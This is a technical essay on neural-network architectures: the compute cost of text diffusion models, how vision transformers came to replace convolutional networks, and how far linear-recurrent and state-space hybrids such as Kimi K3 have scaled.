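A pixel can be slightly wrong and still be useful, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Most text diffusion models therefore hide tokens instead of blurring them. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already included a version for binary data, which flipped bits at random, and Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google extended the approach to text in 2021. In the form that is now common, training picks a fraction t between 0 and 1 at random and replaces each token with a mask with probability t. The loss is

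L = E[ (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | masked text) ]

where the sum runs over the masked tokens and p is the probability that the network gives to the right one. Dividing by t makes up for the smaller number of masked tokens when t is low. The network is an ordinary transformer, except that every position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. To write, it starts with a row of masks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and repeats with the rest.

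The main appeal of text diffusion models is speed. Developers of open-weight versions report about 2.5 times the output speed of ordinary models of similar accuracy, and commercial developers report up to ten times. Supporters also expect better code. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam, 2026) points out that the body of a program often determines which libraries it must import at the top, while an ordinary model writes the top first and can't go back. This limit applies only to a single pass, and today's coding agents reduce the advantage by editing the file afterwards.

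The obstacle has been the amount of compute needed for training. In 2024 Shen Nie and colleagues found that text diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap again with about 1,700 models, using the same kind of experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues used to correct the scaling laws. Under the old scoring method, its diffusion models needed 17.8 times the compute.

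Part of this gap came from the scoring. The old method averages over every order in which a model might fill in the masks, but in practice a model fills in its most confident predictions first. Scoring the same models in that order reduced the gap to 12.8 times. The rest of the reduction came from changing the models to write text in blocks, with diffusion only inside each block, and splitting the network into one part that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block.

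| Design | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once, new scoring | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, split network | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, split network | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, split network | 3.0 |

The last row is less encouraging than it seems. A model with blocks of one token would be an ordinary language model, so some of the saving comes from making the model less like a diffusion model. Blocks of four also limit its speed, because it can generate at most four tokens per pass.

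The scaling trend is more hopeful for diffusion. The fitted curves for the whole-text model imply that the gap shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the LSTM's disadvantage against the transformer grew. But the main experiments stopped at 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of a frontier run, and the two curves' slopes are so similar that a small error in either could reverse the trend.

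Nie and colleagues at Renmin University in Beijing trained LLaDA from scratch and released it in February 2025. It was the first text diffusion model comparable in size to popular open-weight models. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained its successor, iLLaDA, on five times as much text. Their paper, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, compares both with Qwen2.5 7B, a non-diffusion model that Alibaba released in September 2024.

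| | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 12 trillion | 18 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge), before fine-tuning | 65.9 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs), before fine-tuning | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Average of eight tests, before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Average of seven tests, after fine-tuning | 54.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

Before fine-tuning, iLLaDA performed as well as Qwen2.5 after training on two thirds as many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a large gap in training compute. The most likely explanation is that the two models differ in much more than diffusion. iLLaDA came out 21 months later, and Nie and colleagues say they had too little compute for a matched comparison. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA scored ten points lower than Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the reinforcement learning that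 Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not, which is plausible but untested.

By the six-operations rule, training iLLaDA took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Larger text diffusion models may exist. Mercury, from the start-up Inception Labs, and Google's Gemini Diffusion both appeared in the first half of 2025, but neither developer has published a parameter count. In Google's own comparison, Gemini Diffusion roughly matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on HumanEval (89.6 against 90.2) but scored far lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (40.4 against 56.5). Gemini Diffusion is unlikely to have had a frontier-scale training run, since it trails the smallest member of its family on hard questions.

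Diffusion models haven't reached the largest training runs for text either, as far as the public record shows, and there are several reasons to doubt that this will change quickly. Researchers haven't settled on a method. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes a revival of the older approach of adding noise to numerical representations of words, after a few years in which masking had largely replaced it. Ordinary language models also have a training method that Dieleman, who works at Google DeepMind, calls extremely scalable, since a transformer can train on every token of a text at once.

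A shortage of fresh text could help diffusion models, since some studies have found that they keep improving when they train on the same text dozens of times. A lab that only wants their speed can more cheaply fine-tune an ordinary language model into a diffusion model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a model that Google made this way.

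## How fast did vision transformers displace convolutional networks?

The diffusion transformer's patches come from the vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier that Google researchers published in October 2020, 40 months after the transformer. Nearly every leading vision model since AlexNet had been a convolutional network. Within eight months, a ViT had the largest training run of any vision model in Epoch AI's records. ViTs may not have won because of a better architecture, since a convolutional network trained with about the same compute matched their accuracy in 2023.

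### Patches as tokens

Attention needs a weight for every pair of positions, so treating each pixel as a token is far too expensive. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 2.5 billion weights per head in every layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used squares of 16 × 16 pixels as tokens, which cuts the number to under 40,000. The model works as follows:

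- Cut a picture of H × W pixels into patches P pixels wide, which gives HW/P² patches (196 in this case).
- Write out each patch as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per colour for each pixel, and multiply the list by a table of parameters.
- Add a trained list of numbers that marks the patch's position, and put one extra token at the front.
- Run all the tokens through a standard transformer and predict the label from the final state of the extra token.

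Convolutional layers are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A ViT drops most of this built-in structure. Its feed-forward layers still treat every patch alike, but attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first layer, and the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it does learn this, as nearby patches had similar position embeddings after training. Supplying the two-dimensional layout in advance did not improve results.

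Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues had already applied full attention to image patches, but their patches were only 2 × 2 pixels, so the method was practical only for small images. Google's main changes were larger patches and far more training data.

### Small and large datasets

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for three sizes of ViT after pre-training on three sets of labelled pictures.

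| Pre-training data | ViT-Base (86 million parameters) | ViT-Large (307 million) | ViT-Huge (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million pictures | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger vision transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. (A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers.) Larger models did better than smaller ones only when trained on JFT-300M, a private Google image dataset.

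With a few refinements, ViT-Huge reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for Google's best ResNet pre-trained on the same images. Pre-training took 2,500 TPU-v3 core-days, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet. Some of that difference could have come from different training schedules, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, in which ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. On ImageNet alone, the ViTs needed closer to half, with one reaching 87.1% using 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP and a ResNet reaching 87.2% using 3.3 × 10^21.

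ViT's need for hundreds of millions of images was partly due to how it was trained. Three months after ViT, Meta published DeiT, a network the size of ViT-Base trained only on ImageNet. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists DeiT's accuracy as 83.1%, more than five points above Google's result for ViT.

### ViT-22B and the compute frontier

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ViT-G, a vision transformer with two billion parameters that reached a record 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet. Training it took more compute than training any earlier vision model. It came only eight months after the original ViT paper, which is a very short lag, but Google had a head start because it already had the images, as well as the chips and software for training transformers on text.

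In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformer training broke down at around eight billion parameters. Attention scores became so large that softmax put almost all the weight on a single position, and the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them fixed the problem. The team then trained ViT-22B on about four billion labelled images for roughly three passes.

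The next table compares vision models with a leading language or multimodal model of the same period (multimodal models handle pictures as well as text). Most figures come from Epoch AI, but those for the last two vision models are rough estimates from the six-operations rule.

| Vision model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Leading model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
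| Noisy Student (convolutional) | November 2019 | 2.6 × 10^22 | T5 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 |
| ViT-Huge | October 2020 | 4.3 × 10^21 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 72 |
| ViT-G | June 2021 | 5.8 × 10^22 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5 |
| ViT-22B | February 2023 | 1.9 × 10^23 | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 14 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | February 2024 | about 1.6 × 10^23 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | about 300 |
| DINOv3 | August 2025 | about 1.5 × 10^23 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | about 3,300 |

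ViT-22B was at best at the edge of the top ten models by training compute when it came out, 28 months after the first ViT. On Epoch AI's estimate, more than twenty earlier language and multimodal models had used more compute. The six-operations rule gives ViT-22B about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure, but a dozen earlier models had used more than that, though three of them were further-trained versions of PaLM. Rahman and colleagues were therefore generous in placing ViT-22B near the compute frontier in April 2024.

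In 2026 no vision-only model is near the frontier, and ViT-22B is still the largest on record by parameters. The largest open-weight one, described in *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024), has 17.5 billion parameters in its vision part. The compute record is less certain. Meta's Perception Encoder has far fewer parameters than ViT-22B, but it may have used as much compute or more, because its largest version trained on 86 billion image-text samples, more than seven times as many images as ViT-22B processed.

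Larger vision models had training problems of their own. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a 6.7-billion-parameter ViT without labels, mainly on 1.7 billion Instagram images. The model kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 of the million training steps it got worse at labelling individual pixels. They fixed this by adding a loss term that kept the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

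There was also little demand for larger models. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate DINOv3, and one about a twentieth of its size performed nearly as well on many tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses DINO models on Mars exploration robots, which have little compute to spare.

Most large vision transformers now serve as encoders, which turn a picture into tokens for a language model. ViT-22B was the encoder in Google's PaLM-E and PaLI-X, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). Current encoders are mostly much smaller. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders of several open-weight families. The largest, in InternVL3.5, has up to 6 billion parameters. Gemma 3's has 417 million, and Qwen3-VL's has 300 to 400 million, even though the largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion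 parameters in total. The leading closed labs don't publish these numbers.

A larger vision encoder may not improve a multimodal language model much. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders from Google's SigLIP 2 family, using the same language model and image resolution. The 400-million-parameter version averaged 54.5 over eleven tests, and a larger one averaged 54.3.

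### Convolutional networks with the same compute

In January 2022 Meta researchers published ConvNeXt, which has no attention layers but borrows many other design choices from transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ConvNeXt matched or beat the Swin Transformer, a ViT variant that restricts attention to small windows, at similar sizes and ran slightly faster. These results held after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which many researchers had expected to favour transformers.

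Fourteen million images is a small dataset by Google's standards. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) used JFT-4B, which has about four billion. They trained NFNet, a convolutional network from about the same time as the first ViT, without changing its architecture, on budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. On a log-log plot against training compute, the loss fell along a straight line, as it does for language models. The table compares the largest NFNet with ViTs from other Google papers, using the team's estimates of the compute those ViTs would need on the same chips.

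| Model | Type | Pre-training (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An extra step in fine-tuning raised the NFNet to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that ViTs are better in a fair comparison, and concluded that earlier papers had mostly compared them with ResNets that were several years old. That is a reasonable criticism of the twofold to fourfold saving in compute that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured.

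The result depends on the chip, because the team had tuned NFNet for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, they estimate that the NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently in thousands), more than the 210,000 for ViT-g or the 230,000 for SoViT-400m. ImageNet also distinguishes poorly between models at this level. With the pre-trained network left unchanged, ViT-22B scored only 0.25 points higher on it than a ViT with a fifth as many parameters, but almost three points higher on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions. An NFNet could therefore match a ViT on ImageNet but do worse on other tests.

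The runs in this comparison were also much smaller than the largest vision runs. Based on its reported training speed, ViT-22B took about 700,000 core-hours, more than six times as many as the largest NFNet run, and nobody has published a convolutional network trained at that scale.

Models that combined convolution and attention worked at least as well as models that used only one. CoAtNet, which uses convolution in its early layers and attention in the later ones, reached 89.77% accuracy with about the same training resources that an earlier NFNet needed for 89.2%. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021), ViTs beat convolutional networks only when they had both large-scale pre-training and a few convolutional layers in place of the step that cuts the image into patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that the benefit of adding convolutional layers in this way vanished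 in larger models.

The training method often makes a bigger difference than the architecture. In a test of labelling outdoor scenes pixel by pixel, a 3-billion-parameter Swin model trained on labelled pictures scored 66.1%, an 840-million-parameter DINOv3 model scored 74.7%, and a ConvNeXt that had learned from DINOv3 scored 70.4% (*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, 2026).

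### Better scaling or shared tools?

If ViTs won because they scale better, convolutional networks should fall further behind as compute grows, as LSTMs fell further behind transformers in language. Smith and colleagues found no such gap up to 110,000 core-hours, though one may still appear at larger budgets.

The evidence for shared tools is stronger. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their model close to the original transformer partly to reuse language-model software almost unchanged, and they took the sizes of ViT-Base and ViT-Large from BERT. They also tested a ResNet that replaces convolutions with attention along rows and columns. It gave reasonable accuracy for its compute, but the available code ran extremely slowly on Google's chips.

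ViT-22B also borrowed from Google's PaLM language model, according to Google's blog post *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*. One borrowed change, running the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, had made PaLM's training 15% faster. ViT-22B used 54.9% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 46.2% for PaLM. A team scaling up a convolutional network would have had to develop more of these techniques itself.

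Researchers began switching to ViTs in 2020 and 2021, when most of them believed that ViTs scaled better and few were building large multimodal models. Shared tools are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift. The belief in better scaling probably started it, and the convenience of using one architecture for text and images kept it going after Smith and colleagues' result.

Some developers have removed the separate encoder and feed image patches directly into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that this approach needs about three times as much compute to match a model with an encoder, at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. Putting vision-only modules into the earliest layers of the language model worked about as well as a separate encoder. Vision still seems to need some parameters of its own, but they can be part of the transformer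 that handles the text.

### Transformer modules in vision code

Papers from Google and Meta are weak evidence of what everyone else was using. In *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025), Ren, Ye and colleagues examined 55,997 GitHub repositories that use PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks. They extracted 3.1 million modules (pieces of code that each define part of a network) and sorted the repositories into fields by keywords in their names and topic tags. They counted two modules as the same if their code was identical apart from details such as comments and variable names. The overlap between two fields is the number of modules found in both divided by the number found in either. If two fields have the same number of modules, an overlap of 20% means that each shares a third of its modules with the other.

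| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between transformer and vision code | 6.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 19.4% | 19.9% | 10.7% |

The overlap more than doubled in the two years after the ViT paper. It was already 6% the year before, so some of it came from earlier work that added attention to vision models. The overlap fell in 2024, probably for reasons other than vision researchers abandoning transformers. The number of modules in that year's code grew by 35%, and transformer repositories shared more code with text generation and multimodal projects, which can lower their overlap with vision even if vision code doesn't change. The study also misses Google's ViT work, since Google wrote ViT-22B in JAX, a different framework.

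Ren and colleagues also tracked the ten most copied modules of each year. Parts of two convolutional networks, ResNet and Inception, dominated the list from 2018 to 2020, and transformer parts took over from 2021. But ResNet's two basic building blocks were among the few modules developers were still copying after eight years, in as many as seven fields.

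## How far have state-space and linear-recurrent models got?

Transformers now dominate vision as well as language, but their attention layers need a lot of compute on long inputs. Since 2020 researchers have tried to replace those layers with linear recurrence, which reads a sequence step by step into a fixed-size memory, like an LSTM, but runs efficiently on GPUs. The largest model with such layers is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a hybrid of 69 linear-recurrence layers and 24 attention layers. Six years after the first paper on linear attention, K3 ranks close to the best closed models, but its training run was probably not frontier-scale, and no lab has trained a purely recurrent model at close to K3's scale.

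### Why long texts are expensive

The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of a text's length, because the layer compares every token with every earlier one. The model also has to keep every earlier key and value in memory, in a store called the KV cache, because later tokens may attend to any of them.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of K3's code and technical report, calculates how large the model's cache would be with ordinary attention. Each layer has 96 heads and would store 49,152 bytes per token. For one user's text of a million tokens, that is about 49 GB per layer and over 4.5 TB across 93 layers. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed list of numbers per token for all the heads. This makes the cache about 42 times smaller, but it still grows with every token.

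GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so neither mattered much in 2020. Labs now sell models that can process a million tokens, largely for agents that work through large code repositories.

### Attention without the softmax

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced linear attention in June 2020. In simplified form, it drops the softmax and uses the raw score of each earlier token as its weight. The output for token t is then

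oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = qₜᵀ Sₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The query is outside the sum, so the layer can add each token's key and value into one table of numbers, S, and then discard the key and value. In K3, each head's table has 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text is. Ordinary attention can't do this because the softmax makes every weight depend on the current query in a way that can't be pulled out of the sum.

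Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one. A token with key (1, 0) and value 10 arrives, then one with key (0, 1) and value 4, and the memory becomes (10, 4). A query of (1, 0) correctly returns 10. If a third token arrives with key (1, 0) and value 3, the memory becomes (13, 4), and the same query returns 13, which is neither the old value nor the new one. With keys of 128 numbers, such collisions are unavoidable after 128 tokens, because at most 128 keys can be orthogonal to one another.

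### S4 and Mamba

State-space models reached nearly the same equation from control theory, where engineers describe a system by a hidden state that changes with each input:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ
yₜ = C xₜ

Here uₜ is the input at step t, xₜ is the memory, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are tables of parameters. No non-linear function sits between one step and the next, so the chain of steps multiplies out into a single sum:

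yₜ = CB uₜ + CAB uₜ₋₁ + CA²B uₜ₋₂ + …

This is a convolution with a very long filter, which a GPU can compute for the whole sequence at once. An LSTM can't be computed this way, because its gates depend on the previous step's output.

S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford published in late 2021, made the idea practical. Earlier work had found a matrix A that makes the memory a good summary of the past, but computing its powers was too slow. S4 writes A as a diagonal matrix plus a small correction, which makes the filter fast to compute. It was the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, a test in which the model reads a picture as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two points.

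In S4, A, B and C are the same at every step, so a filler word changes the memory by the same rule as an important name. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, computes B, C and a step size from the current token. The step size controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, so the layer can skip some tokens and remember others. Because the filter is no longer fixed, Mamba can't use the convolution shortcut. But two linear steps in a row still combine into one, so a GPU can merge steps in groups instead of computing them one at a time. The largest model in the Mamba paper had 2.8 billion parameters.

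Mamba-2, published in May 2024, reduced the state-transition matrix A to a single number per head. This makes it a form of linear attention with a forget gate, so research on state-space models and research on linear attention had converged on the same kind of model.

### From DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Moonshot, lists the update rules of these designs side by side. In the table, αₜ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down the old memory, βₜ sets how strongly the layer writes, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged.

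| Design | Memory update | Effect on the old memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (2020) | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ | keeps everything |
| DeltaNet (2021) | Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | overwrites what the new key returns |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | fades all of it at one rate |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | fades at one rate, then overwrites |
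| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ | fades each row at its own rate, then overwrites |

DeltaNet fixes the collision in the example above. Before writing, the layer looks up the new key in the memory and gets 10. With βₜ = 1, it then writes only the difference between the new value and that result, 3 − 10 = −7. The memory becomes (3, 4), and a query of (1, 0) now returns 3.

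Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) fades each row of its memory at its own rate before writing. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, (10, 4) becomes (9, 2), and the write then gives (3, 2). One row can hold its contents across a whole document while another clears within a few tokens. The layer computes new rates from every token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA with equal rates is Gated DeltaNet, and that a single number, βₜ, still controls each overwrite.

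Zhang and colleagues tested the designs with two-layer models on three tasks: repeating random tokens in reverse order, looking up values by key, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every training length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, whose memory fades but is never overwritten, failed all three tasks. Because the models were so small, the results show what the update rule can do on its own but don't establish how a large model would perform.

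### Six years of growing models

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters (active) | Recurrent to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | May 2023 | Bo Peng and volunteers | 14 billion | all recurrent |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Gu and Dao | 2.8 billion | all recurrent |
| Jamba | March 2024 | AI21 Labs | 52 billion (12 billion) | 7 to 1 |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | MiniMax | 456 billion (46 billion) | 7 to 1 |
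| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | Nvidia | 56 billion | 54 to 10 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Alibaba | 80 billion (3 billion) | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | Moonshot | 48 billion (3 billion) | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Alibaba | 397 billion (17 billion) | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 to 24 |

The first linear attention and S4 models were far smaller than any in the table. RWKV is a recurrent design that grew out of a volunteer project, and its 14-billion-parameter version was for a while the largest recurrent language model. Companies with a lot of chips became interested only after Mamba, and they nearly always kept some attention layers in their models.

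The list leaves out several large hybrids. Raschka's gallery puts Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and Ling 2.5, from China's Ant Group, at a trillion. K3 was therefore not the first trillion-parameter hybrid, though it has far more parameters than any other hybrid.

Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Moonshot published Kimi Linear on October 30, 2025, and launched K3 on July 16, 2026 (launch date from Moonshot's announcement, via SemiAnalysis). K3 has 58 times as many total parameters as Kimi Linear and 35 times as many active ones. Moonshot was probably already planning K3 when it published Kimi Linear, so the time from its first internal test of the design to K3 was longer than the eight and a half months between the two releases.

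### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax was the first to build a hybrid with several hundred billion parameters, and it reused the design in its M1 model in June 2025. That October, in the same week that Kimi Linear came out, MiniMax released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in every layer.

Soon after the release, MiniMax explained that its hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of a year earlier, but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale and on harder problems. Tests that reveal this weakness use a lot of compute, which makes comparing designs slow. The software for running hybrids was also much less mature, so the theoretical savings didn't make the service cheaper. MiniMax still expected efficient attention to become the better choice eventually, because texts are getting longer faster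 than chips are improving.

Of these reasons, the weakness in reasoning is the most worrying for linear recurrence, but MiniMax published no measurements of it. MiniMax's hybrid used an older kind of linear attention, without DeltaNet's overwriting, and only one in eight of its layers used full attention. M2 is good evidence against that hybrid, but weaker evidence against a model like K3.

MiniMax's later model M3 has 428 billion parameters and doesn't go back to linear recurrence either. It uses sparse attention, which keeps the softmax but applies it to only a few earlier tokens. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, explain the method:

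- The layer divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
- A small extra set of queries and keys scores every block.
- For each group of heads, the layer keeps the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, and runs ordinary attention on those 2,048 tokens or fewer.

At a million tokens, this cuts the attention arithmetic per token by a factor of 28.4. Lai and colleagues tested it on a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, where it performed about as well as ordinary attention. On an H800 chip, it processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. They chose sparse softmax attention over linear attention partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible, which fits MiniMax's complaint about M1's design.

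Sparse attention's scoring step uses much shorter vectors but still compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. The model also has to keep the whole KV cache, because a later token may need any block. Linear recurrence avoids both problems but loses exact details. Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Kimi Linear* that future models could combine the two methods.

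### Exact recall

A fixed-size memory can't reproduce every token of a long text. *Kimi Linear* acknowledges that linear attention still trails full attention at exact copying and at picking out details from very long texts. Agents need these abilities to look up a function name in a large code repository, for example. Adding a few full-attention layers fixes much of this. Moonshot trained small models with different mixtures of the two kinds of attention, using the same compute for each, and measured perplexity (lower is better) on text outside the training set.

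| KDA layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The differences are small. Ratios of one to one and three to one performed almost equally well, and Moonshot chose three to one because it runs faster. Seven to one, the ratio in Jamba and MiniMax-01, was slightly worse. At fifteen to one, the hybrid did worse than attention alone.

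### Slow programs on fast chips

Linear recurrence needs little arithmetic, but GPUs are poorly suited to the kind it needs. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on its matrix units, which can only multiply one matrix by another, and about 67 trillion on its general-purpose cores. Updating a KDA memory one token at a time involves only multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, so it runs on the slower, general-purpose cores. A text of a million tokens would also take a million steps, one after another.

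Moonshot's program, FlashKDA, processes tokens in blocks of 16. It does the calculation within each block as matrix multiplications and updates the memory once per block, so a million tokens take 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million. The result is the same as going token by token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot also limited how fast a row of K3's memory can fade, so that FlashKDA could use the GPU's matrix units on these blocks. A row keeps at least 0.7% of its contents at each step, whereas in Kimi Linear it could lose nearly everything.

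Optimising GPU programs has taken specialists a long time, but this may be changing. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on this late in the model's development.

### Prefix caching

An agent repeatedly sends a language model the same long conversation with a little new text at the end. Servers save time by storing the KV cache and reusing it for the unchanged part, which is called prefix caching. This is simple with attention because the cache has a separate entry for each token, so a server can truncate it after any token.

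After 10,000 tokens, a recurrent memory holds a mixture of all of them, and the server can't recover what it held after 9,000. To reuse one request's work for another, the server has to save a copy of the memory at exactly the point where the two requests diverge, and in K3 one copy takes about 220 MB. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, used to save copies only at the edges of blocks several thousand tokens long, so two requests that shared almost their whole prompt could fail to share any work (vLLM, 2026). Its developers and Moonshot rebuilt the system so that it can save a copy partway through a block, and a new request duplicates that copy before adding to it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that other hybrid models now benefit from the same change.

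Prefix caching makes a large difference to K3's input price. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens but $0.30 for cached ones, and Kimi reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million, less than a fifth of the full price. A hybrid without prefix caching would lose most of its advantage over an ordinary transformer that has it.

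Moonshot seems to have underestimated the problem. *Kimi Linear* presents KDA as a drop-in part that needs no changes to caching or scheduling, but nine months later Kimi wrote that KDA posed new challenges for prefix caching. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes similar work on SGLang, a rival program, and its list of difficulties includes a memory that is overwritten in place.

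### Savings that appear only in long texts

K3's KDA layers use the same amount of memory for a ten-token text as for a million-token one. The 69 attention layers they replaced would use less for short texts, so the hybrid needs more memory than a pure MLA model below about 2,900 tokens, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. At a million tokens, the hybrid needs about 29 GB, compared with 112 GB for the pure MLA model. The reduction can never exceed a factor of 93/24, or 3.9, because the memory used by the remaining 24 attention layers still grows with the length of the text.

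Kimi Linear's speed advantage also grows with text length. It processed inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as a matching MLA model, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. It generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

Pre-training usually uses short texts. Moonshot used windows of 4,096 tokens when comparing its Kimi Linear models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model with three KDA layers to each attention layer, reports that the main stage used 17.5 trillion tokens in windows of about 8,000. Recurrent layers hardly speed up training at these lengths, so a lab that wanted a better chatbot in 2022 had little to gain from them. The benefit came when customers started paying for agents that read hundreds of thousands of tokens. This change in demand probably helped hybrids as much as any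 improvement in the update rule.

### Kimi Linear against full attention

Moonshot trained three models with the same number of parameters on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used MLA in every layer, one mixed MLA with Gated DeltaNet, and one was Kimi Linear.

| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
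| EvalPlus (short programs) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
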